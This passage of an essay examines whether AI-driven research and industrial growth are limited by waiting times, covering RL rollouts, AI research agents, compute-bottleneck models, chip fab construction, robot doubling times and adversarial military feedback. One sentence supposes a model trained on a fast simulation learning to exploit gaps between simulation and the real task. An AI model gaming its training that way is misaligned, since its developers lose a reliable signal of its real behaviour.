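These limits are uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100. They assume batches of 4 million tokens, but DeepSeek has already used batches about 15 times as large. Cutting latency tenfold would allow runs 100 times as large in the same time. Engineers could also build wider models with fewer layers, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance.

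### Waiting for an attempt to finish

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Many attempts can run side by side, but the steps within each attempt happen in order. The model writes one token after another, and if it runs a program that takes an hour, it must wait an hour for the output. The table shows the minimum time for 500 updates, an invented number, if each update waits for a fresh set of attempts.

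| Task | Length of one attempt | Time for 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a short mathematics problem | 1 minute | 8 hours |
| Running a small machine-learning experiment | 2.5 hours | 52 days |
| Testing a mixture in the GPT-5 protein laboratory | 20 hours | 14 months |

More chips would allow more attempts per update but would not shorten each attempt. The extra attempts may still reduce the number of updates needed, since McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have especially large critical batch sizes. In these tasks, success often depends partly on luck, and it is hard to tell which of many actions caused it.

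A company can also start new attempts before the previous ones have finished, and train on whatever results have arrived. This keeps the chips busy and allows more frequent updates. But some of the attempts then come from an older version of the model, and the longer they take, the less useful they are for judging how the current version behaves. For tasks that last weeks, the company might do better to score partial progress or train on a faster simulation, though the model might learn to exploit differences between the simulation and the real task.

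### What AI research agents wait for

Two studies published in 2026 recorded how AI agents spend their time when they do machine-learning research. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents topics in computer science and had them think of an idea, test it and write a paper. The agents produced 117 papers and took an average of 4.1 to 13 hours per paper, depending on the agent. Experiments took 67 to 83% of that time.

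If everything except the experiments had been instantaneous, the agents would have finished only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The true limit on the speedup is probably higher, because the experiment stage seems to include writing and fixing code as well as waiting for it to run.

Zhang and colleagues also had one agent, OpenAI's Codex, redo the eight topics that needed graphics chips, using much more powerful H100 hardware instead of an A6000. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10, and they concluded that poor experimental design, rather than a lack of computing power, had held it back. They don't report whether the work finished sooner. In the main study, Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average, so it may not have had much use for faster chips, though a more ambitious agent might have. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

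*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that spent about ten weeks trying to improve the design of an image-recognition model. The agent usually took less than a minute to edit the code, then submitted a training job to a shared computer cluster and waited. Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks, with queueing often the longest part, so an infinitely fast agent would have finished at most 1.1 times as fast.

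Much of this delay came from how the project was run. Half of the substantial training runs took less than about 2.5 hours, and the project used about 2,400 chip-hours in total, an average of fewer than two chips at a time. A few reserved chips would have removed the queue. Safdar and Saadeldin also made the agent test one change at a time, so it could tell what caused each result.

In one stretch, the agent tested 29 changes, kept six and undid the other 23. After each failure it went back to the same design, so with enough chips it could have tested several changes to that design at once. The 29 tests might then have fitted into fewer than ten rounds. But the agent would have had fewer failures to learn from before choosing the next change, and two changes that each helped might not have worked together.

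### Scarce chips and slow experiments

A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run in a year, but the company can still affect how long each one takes by choosing how many chips to give it. Suppose a company has one cluster for three months and wants to run 100 experiments, each needing 1% of the computing the cluster can do in that time.

| Experiments at once | Duration of each | Rounds in three months |
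|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 days | 1 |
| 10 | 9 days | 10 |
| 1 | 22 hours | 100 |

The company runs 100 experiments in every row, but in the last row its researchers get 100 chances to learn from a result instead of one. In practice, the company would lose some efficiency there, because a small experiment has a small critical batch size and can't make good use of the whole cluster. Still, researchers who think very fast would have a good reason to run fewer experiments at once and get each result sooner.

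The main dispute about AI research concerns the total of 100. The dispute is whether AI systems that took over the research would soon run out of useful things to do if the company got no additional chips. Trammell's question of how many researchers can usefully work at once is separate.

### The case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the balance discussed earlier between more AI researchers and harder-to-find ideas. Values above 1 mean that progress accelerates. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed improvement. The estimate for Stockfish was 0.83, with a margin of error that includes 1. Estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1 but less reliable.

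Epoch AI cautions that the simple model behind this threshold treats thinking as the only input. If experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing they need, an explosion is less likely than the model implies. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more demanding ideas. The Stockfish estimate doesn't settle how much experiments matter, because it measures research effort by the number of tests, which need both programmers and computers.

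Tom Davidson of Forethought set out a more precise version of the objection, and replied to it, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of computing power, both relative to today. Then

$$\text{speed of progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

This is the same kind of average that Jones uses for research tasks, with ρ (rho) in place of θ, so a lower value again means a tighter bottleneck. The table shows the speed of progress, relative to today, when K stays at 1.

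| Increase in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Davidson quotes Epoch, which says there is no good estimate of ρ for AI research but points to a study of American factories that implies a value of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as it is today. Progress would then slow as the easier discoveries ran out.

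### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The factory estimates describe what happens when firms hire more workers, not when workers become cleverer or think faster. They also come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, which is a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold change. If a factory doubles its staff overnight, people get in each other's way at first, but over the years it reorganises to make use of them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

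He also argues that the real input is experiments rather than chips. If new methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Researchers with plenty of time to think could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient.

A commenter on the post points out that the formula is symmetrical, so if unlimited labour can't get far without more chips, unlimited chips can't get far without more labour either. The commenter estimates that computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by only three or four. If ρ were strongly negative, the extra chips should have stopped helping long ago. This is a good reason to doubt values such as −1, but a weaker reason to doubt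 −0.2.

Davidson concludes that a bottleneck is unlikely to matter much in the early stages. The table partly supports him. With ten times as much labour, the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference, but with 1,000 times as much, the speeds already differ threefold. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which better software alone has, within a year, the same effect as increasing training computation 100,000-fold.

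### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total computing power, 10 million chip-years, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800, of median ability | 4,000, like those at today's companies | 200,000, as good as the best in the world |
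| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp has as much computing power as NormalCorp but much less labour, and most people would expect it to achieve far less. If losing that much labour would be so damaging, gaining at least as much should help a lot. Greenblatt expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

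The comparison is somewhat unfair to SlowCorp, which would do badly partly because its methods were developed in companies with many more researchers per chip. If it had always been short of people, it would have automated more of its work and lost less. AutomatedCorp's methods might not yet make good use of so many researchers, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to develop better ones.

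The thought experiment also leaves out waiting time. SlowCorp couldn't complete an ordinary training run in one week, however many chips it had. For AutomatedCorp's researchers, a three-month training run would feel like 12.5 years. Readers are supposed to ignore both problems, so the estimate of 20 reflects only the effect of scarce chips. It doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the researchers had to keep waiting for long runs.

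### Experiments close to full size

The strongest reply to Davidson is that many small experiments can't replace a few large ones. On this view, research is limited by how many experiments companies can run at close to the size of their largest models. More efficient software doesn't increase that number if companies also use it to make their largest models better.

Davidson answers that the world's supply of chips has grown much more slowly than the largest training runs. The number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. But the number of researchers also grew quickly in that time, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer such experiments. Some discoveries also require capable models. Experiments on GPT-2, a weak language model OpenAI released in 2019, would probably not have revealed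 how to train models that reason through long problems, because GPT-2 could hardly solve any.

Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. This finding is evidence against the most optimistic forecasts, but it covers only advances made by people, and a better theorist might have needed fewer large tests.

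*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates ρ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the result depends heavily on whether the relevant input is computing power or large experiments. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. That suggests chips can readily replace researchers, and presumably the reverse, so there would be no hard bottleneck. But large experiments became more expensive because the models grew. If large experiments are the relevant input, the same spending suggests that companies need them in almost fixed proportion to researchers, so extra AI researchers would add very little.

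The data are poor. The researchers had only one figure for how much computing power a company uses for experiments compared with training, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests instead. For example, a company could give similar teams the same problem but different numbers of chips, limit the size of their experiments, and check whether the methods they found still worked in a much larger model.

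### Retraining each generation

An improved training method makes AI systems that do research more capable only after the company has used it to train a new model. If every run takes three months, ten generations take two and a half years, even if the AI systems think of each improvement instantly. But a more efficient method can shorten the next run. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and each generation halves the computing needed to train the same model. The table shows what happens over ten runs, depending on how the company uses this gain in efficiency.

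| Use of the efficiency gain | Length of tenth run | Total training time | Effective computing in tenth run, relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for better models | 3 months | 30 months | 512 times |
| Half for better models, half for shorter runs | 4 days | 10 months | 23 times |
| All for shorter runs | 4 hours | 6 months | No change |

"Effective computing" is the amount of computing the original method would have needed to get the same result. In the middle row, run times shrink so fast that an endless series of runs would take only about ten months in total. So retraining slows the process but doesn't necessarily stop it from accelerating.

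The series can't go on forever. By the time effective computing had risen 100,000-fold, which is Davidson's threshold, each run in the middle row would last about a minute, less than the nine-minute latency minimum for DeepSeek's model. A company could avoid this limit by retraining less often. Five ten-week runs would also achieve the 100,000-fold increase within a year if each used methods ten times as efficient as the last. Researchers would then have to find a tenfold improvement during each run, with help from the previous generation of AI.

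Many improvements don't require a new model. A company can give an existing model better tools or instructions within hours. It can also continue training the existing weights by reinforcement learning, without repeating the months of training on text. This "post-training" lets researchers use some discoveries long before the next full training run. How long they can keep doing so depends on how much of the model's ability is fixed by its original training.

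Small experiments also shorten the loop by letting researchers reject bad ideas before a large run. But their results can be misleading. When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved from a model with 5.8 million weights to one with 22 million, and to a harder set of images, three of its earlier findings reversed. For example, blending pairs of training images had lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger one's by 0.77. The agent had carried over its old settings without checking them, and it needed several more experiments to correct the mistake. A company that made the same mistake in a three-month run might not find out until the run was over.

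## How fast can factories, chips and robots be scaled up?

An AI company that wants to run ten times as many experiments needs ten times as many chips, and it can buy them only if the factories to make them already exist. Factories take months or years to open, and extra computing power does not directly shorten that time. Better planning might shorten it, and so might robots, especially if they could build the factories that make more robots.

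### Opening a chip factory

A production ramp is the period from the decision to build a factory to full output. It is unusually long for chip factories, called fabs. Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the stages in CSET's *The US Wants to Get Better at Manufacturing Chips*.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Obtaining land and permits | Depends on the country |
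| Constructing the building | A year or more |
| Installing and testing the equipment | Another year |
| Raising output to commercial volume | Three months or more |

A large fab can hold 2,000 machines with about 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest. A company also has to order specialised equipment long before the building is ready. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay on how fast a fully automated economy could grow, puts the lead time for such equipment at over a year.

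C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, gives longer figures. SemiWiki quotes him as saying in 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was responding to Elon Musk's plan to build a fab, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years because of labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TSMC now knows which local contractors it can rely on, and its later Arizona fabs may take closer to two years.

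Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, counts 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work around the clock. An older comparison suggests that permits matter more. TrendForce reports CSET's figures for 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took 736 days from groundbreaking to production in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. That gap is less than three months, while Exyte's gap, which includes the time before groundbreaking, is about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because the two sets of fabs differ in age and size, but it suggests that a government could shorten the wait by speeding up permits, without new technology.

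### One wafer's passage

A finished fab still takes months to produce its first chips. Machines build chips in dozens of patterned layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon. Each layer goes on top of the last, so most of the steps, which can number more than a thousand, have to happen in order. By industry estimates, a wafer of advanced chips takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, and cutting, packaging and testing the chips takes several more.

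A simple rule connects this latency to the fab's throughput:

$$\text{wafers in progress} = \text{wafers started per week} \times \text{weeks per wafer}$$

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and takes 16 weeks to finish each one has 160,000 in progress. If it doubles its equipment, it can start 20,000 a week, but each wafer still takes about 16 weeks. Spare machines shorten that time a little, because wafers spend part of it queueing. Fabs also let urgent batches jump the queue, but this makes the other wafers wait longer.

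The months a wafer takes to go through a fab also slow down fault-finding. In a new fab many of the chips don't work, and engineers have to find out why. If they had to wait for finished chips to judge each repair, three repairs in sequence would take about a year. They avoid much of this delay by inspecting wafers partway through, running a few steps in isolation and trying different repairs on different wafers at once. An AI system might diagnose each fault faster and so need fewer repairs, but some faults show up only in the finished chip.

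### What extra factories can hide

If a fab takes three years to build, a company that opens one every year has about three under construction at any time. Its customers see capacity rise each year and don't notice the delay. This works as long as the company predicts demand correctly. If demand jumps unexpectedly, the company will wait years for the first wafer from any fab it starts in response, even if it starts twenty at once.

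Introducing a new process at several fabs in parallel can make the eventual increase in output much larger. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, TSMC planned to introduce its newest manufacturing process at five fab phases within a year and aimed to make 45% more wafers in the first year than the previous process did in its first year. When engineers at one phase find the cause of a fault, the others can use the fix, but a fault in the shared process will affect all five.

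Twenty fabs would also compete for the same machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it and its suppliers would have to expand their factories first. In the meantime, chipmakers can convert existing production lines. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC is converting some older lines to a newer process but still expects supply to remain tight for about three years.

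### Learning by building

Factories also improve with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubles. If the first aeroplane costs c₁, the nth costs

$$c_n = c_1\, n^{-b}$$

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2 to the power of −b. With b = 0.32, the cost falls by a fifth per doubling. Engineers call this a learning curve.

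The most famous example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built during the Second World War. The first took 244 days, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel. This was partly a publicity stunt, and workers had assembled large sections of the ship beforehand, so the five days didn't include most of the work.

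*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used wartime records to account for the equipment that the yards acquired over time, which considerably reduced the estimated effect of learning by doing. Economists had long treated the Liberty ships as proof of that effect, but earlier studies had left out both investment and quality. The yards gained some of their speed by building worse ships. Cracks appeared in many of the welded hulls, and a few ships broke in two.

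A company that wants to expand production quickly needs to know whether its costs fall with the number of units built or with time. If they fall with the number built, ten plants that share their experience can cut costs as much in one month as one plant can in ten months. If they fall because suppliers, tools and ideas elsewhere are improving, building more plants won't make them fall sooner.

The effect of production experience on costs is usually impossible to separate from the effect of time. When production grows at a steady percentage, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in an almost straight line over time, so a statistical model can't distinguish the two. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War as a natural experiment because American military production rose steeply and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured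 car, for instance, peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling.

The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

| Data | Fall per doubling of total output | Fall per year from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 14% | 23% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 4% | 5% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 5% |

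Overall, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to experience and half to the passage of time. In the labour data, a tenfold increase in total output cuts the hours per unit by 39%, about as much as waiting 23 months. Parallel plants could therefore save nearly two years if each plant could use all the others' experience. Wartime shipyards shared only some of their experience, and estimates of how much this helped range from mild to quite important. AI-run plants might do better because they could share every record immediately.

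"Time" in these estimates stands for all improvement that didn't depend on how many units a plant had built, including improvement from research. It isn't a physical wait like the growth of a cell culture, so AI systems that did years of research in months could speed up this half as well, except where the research needs slow experiments.

### The price of hurry

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, coined the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost of doing the same work in less time. In a joke they use to illustrate it, a British lord tells an American that a perfect lawn takes good soil, seed and five centuries of watering and mowing. Their more practical example is research, where doubling annual spending and halving the time typically produces less knowledge.

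The cost of finishing a research project sooner can rise steeply. Suppose the knowledge a laboratory gains each month grows with the square root of its monthly spending. To finish in half the time, it has to learn twice as fast, which takes four times the monthly spending and twice the total budget. A one-year project that costs $100 million would cost $1.2 billion if the laboratory completed it in a month. The square root is an invented example, but any relation with diminishing returns would also make faster work cost more in total.

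But many real projects run slower than the cheapest pace, so they can save money by speeding up. Among 459 oil and gas projects between 1997 and 2010, finishing a month earlier would have reduced costs on average, and one calculation put the saving at $6.3 million per project. Fabs show the same pattern. Building one in the United States takes much longer than in Taiwan and costs about twice as much. AI management might therefore bring slow builders up to the best current speed at no extra cost. Dierickx and Cool's argument matters more for going well beyond that speed, such as building a fab in two months.

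### Three loops with different delays

Chips are both a product of AI-assisted research and an input to it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. Forethought calls the numbers in the last two columns very rough.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth in effective computing |
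|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Number of chips | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

The feedback loops with the longest delays are the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so even a small improvement in the robots makes growth speed up. Software research, by contrast, first has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

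The software loop could repeat a dozen times while a fab is being built, so a software explosion, if one happened, would run almost entirely on chips from fabs that already exist or are on the way. The delay for chip technology falls between those of software and fab construction, and depends on what changes. A fab can often start making a new chip design straight away, but an improved version of ASML's machines has to be built and installed first.

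Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI improves, and describes three scenarios. In the gradual case, software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, and growth speeds up only as AI and robots expand industry as a whole. In the bumpy case, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls while industry catches up. In the rapid case, software improves at least a millionfold within months and produces inventions that make factories much faster to build.

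In the rapid case, even with a design for a fab that can be built quickly, today's factories have to make the new construction equipment, so their lead times apply to the first batch. The speedup comes with the second generation of factories, unless the AI finds a method that works with existing equipment.

### How soon could robots double their number?

If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots, and the key figure would be how long they take to double in number. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates this doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machines but plenty of AI to direct them.

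One way is to ask how fast factories produce their own value in new equipment:

$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{\text{value of physical capital}}{\text{value added per year}}$$

Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added for American manufacturing in 2022, which makes about two years. Both figures must be in trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private physical capital in the United States at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio. (Forethought's summary table also prints the formula upside down, but its calculation is the right way round.)

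Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Building complex factories quickly costs more, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but robots could work day and night, which should more than make up for both. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. The adjusted doubling time is a year or less, and much of the reduction depends on the guess about management.

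The other way is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A five-month doubling time for robots is too optimistic, as Forethought explains. A robot's price includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double within a year, new factories would have to pay for themselves ten times as fast. To keep up with a five-month doubling, the factories would also have to open within weeks. Allowing for both constraints gives a doubling time of one to two years, which cheap AI labour in place of human engineers might halve.

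In the main text, Forethought concludes that doubling would take about a year, "rather than a month or a decade". In the appendix, it goes through the same estimates but concludes "a few years". The difference matters because Forethought's later calculation of how fast robots could eventually multiply starts from a one-year doubling time.

### The rest of the economy has to double too

A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double. Robots are only a small part of what has to double, which also includes steelworks, power stations and machine-tool factories.

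The essay calculates the doubling time from government tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. If x is a list of each industry's yearly output, then

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is new equipment for an economy that grows at rate g. If a single industry uses up 40% of its output, spends 10% on replacements and needs a dollar of equipment per dollar of yearly output, half of its output is left for growth, and g is 0.5 a year. With 398 industries, a computer finds the mix that grows fastest. The table gives doubling times in months, and each row adds one complication.

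| | Factories run as now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 |
| Harder mining and less fossil fuel | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery and construction take time | 18 | 14 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 |

Construction delays add little to the doubling time. The materials for a building arrive gradually, so on average they sit unused for only about half the construction time, and a growing economy always has other buildings nearing completion. The table assumes an average wait of six months for building materials and one month for equipment. Raising the wait for building materials to two years, which is closer to a fab's schedule, would lengthen the doubling time by only about five months in a version of the model without the mining costs.

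These figures describe an economy that already has the right industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the American economy today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Shifting to that mix would take several years with current methods, according to the essay. That delay is a strong reason to doubt that the first doubling could take only a year, though the model also leaves out all technological progress beyond automation.

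### Robot production in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes each year and how quickly that number has been doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
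| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Production of humanoid robots already seems to be growing faster than Forethought's estimate, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. A small industry can also grow quickly by taking parts, workers and buildings from larger ones, which it can no longer do once it makes up a large part of the economy.

The first shortage would probably be in precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if every one went into humanoids. At its current growth rate, humanoid production would reach that level about two and a half years after 2025. Making reducers doesn't require a clean room, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand exploded.

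New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The United States relied heavily on conversions in the Second World War, when its fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production, which had almost no existing industry to convert, took four years to build up.

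If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories, and they don't account for robots building robots, so their forecast applies to the years before Forethought's feedback loop takes hold. That loop could start only once there were many capable robots.

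### From a year to a few days

Forethought expects the number of robots to double faster and faster, eventually in days or weeks. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Forethought estimates from the learning curves of other industries that the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. The next table applies that range to a starting stock of 100,000 robots whose first doubling takes a year.

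| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double every week | Number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 5 million |
| 3 | 5 years | 14 billion |
| 5 | 8 years | 38 trillion |

If the first doubling took three years, the times would roughly triple. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoids, if they used 5% of it and each needed only as much energy as a human body. Extrapolating the learning curves to that number gives a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest. Less than a second is physically absurd for a machine that has to move and shape matter, so the learning curve must stop applying at some point, but the calculation can't show where.

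The wartime data suggest slower learning. Lafond and colleagues estimate that experience alone would take about 5 doublings to halve the labour per unit, 9 to halve contract prices and 18 to halve unit costs. Some of the industries in Forethought's list need up to ten doublings. With ten, doubling the number of robots would still take about six weeks when they reached the limit set by sunlight. Faster progress would have to come from research. AI might well supply it, but the speed would then depend on how quickly researchers could test new machines as well as on how many robots they had built.

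Forethought uses organisms to show that very fast doubling is possible. A fruit fly becomes an adult in about seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double their population in about six weeks.

These examples show that complicated moving things can copy themselves in days. But a laboratory fly eats food that other organisms and people have produced, and those days don't include the time it takes to grow that food. A robot economy would also have to copy the mines, refineries and power stations that supply it. Flies also can't smelt steel or make general-purpose chips, and Forethought accepts that more flexible machines might take longer to reproduce.

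Energy may set a firmer limit. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that it limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. A solar panel currently takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy powered only by such panels couldn't double every week, however good its robots were, unless it could make panels with about a fiftieth of the energy.

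## What if the result to wait for is an opponent's response?

An opponent in a war or a negotiation can choose when to respond, and may delay because the other side is in a hurry, whereas the time a factory takes to open doesn't depend on who is waiting for it. The opponent can also hide its response or stage a false one, and it learns from whatever the other side did to provoke a response.

Suppose an army introduces a new jammer and wants to know how the enemy will change its drones. For a month, hardly any drones appear. The jammer may have worked, or the enemy may be saving its drones for an attack or waiting for a new model. A laboratory can repeat a puzzling test on a fresh culture, but the army would be repeating its test on an enemy that has already seen the jammer.

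### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described conflict as a contest between two decision loops. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts (OODA). According to *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Boyd used the term for years before defining it on paper in a final briefing, finished in January 1996. In Boyd's version, a side's experience and expectations affect what it notices and can lead straight to action without a separate decision, so the four steps don't form a simple sequence.

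AI can speed up much of one side's cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian system called Avengers automatically detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. Software can also help interpret reports and compare options. It speeds up action less, unless the action is itself digital, such as changing a drone's radio settings.

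None of this makes the opponent respond sooner. If each side needs ten days to answer the other's last move, a full exchange takes 20 days. If AI cuts one side's time to an hour, the exchange still takes just over ten days, about half as long. The faster side could repeat its own loop about 240 times in those ten days, but it would get only one new reply to learn from.

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd proposed using extra speed to operate "inside" an opponent's decision loop, acting again before the opponent has dealt with the previous move. The opponent then keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. This causes confusion, but it also makes the opponent's responses hard to learn from, because nobody can tell which of several moves a late response was meant to answer. It also doesn't help if the faster side needs something only the opponent can give, such as agreement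 to a ceasefire.

Unlike a cell's growth rate, an opponent's pace isn't fixed. If both sides use AI, their exchanges could become much faster, but one side can't make that happen alone.

### Why extra copies help less

Russian teams of three or four soldiers repeatedly probe Ukrainian lines to find firing positions and weak points, according to Sweijs and colleagues. A defender who shoots gives away a position, so defenders can hide theirs by holding fire. If the attackers sent a thousand teams on the same night, the defenders would see one large attack and respond to that, so the attackers would not get a thousand independent results. The defenders would also learn where the attackers most wanted to break through.

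*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how much damage a single probe can do. It studies a bandit problem, like the doctor's choice between two treatments, but with an opponent who reacts to the player's moves. In the paper's example, the opponent secretly picks one possible opening move. If the player opens with that move, it loses a point in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing. The player can't learn to avoid the bad opening by experiment, because it has only one first move.

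The standard measure of regret would not detect this mistake. It measures how much better the player could have done by changing its action in each round, with the opponent still reacting to the player's original moves. After a bad opening, every action is equally bad, so the regret is zero. Arora and colleagues proposed "policy regret", which also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different plan. They proved that for any learning method, there is an opponent against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

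Learning becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the last few moves. The player can then repeat each action long enough that earlier actions hardly affect the average result, and learn from that average. Over 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed limit on regret is about 460, compared with 100 against an opponent who doesn't react (ignoring constants and logarithms). The player repeats each action about 22 times, so it gets only about 460 separate results to learn from. Extra copies of the player can't do the repetitions in parallel, because the opponent has to experience them one after another.

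Testing different moves on different opponents would be closer to a laboratory experiment, but opponents may share what they learn. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, quotes the retired general Mick Ryan as saying that Russia, China and North Korea exchange insights in near real time. Opponents can also learn from public sources. According to the Lowy Institute, Russian forces studied social media videos of Ukraine's new interceptor drones, and soon flew their own drones higher, repainted them and gave them the ability to dodge.

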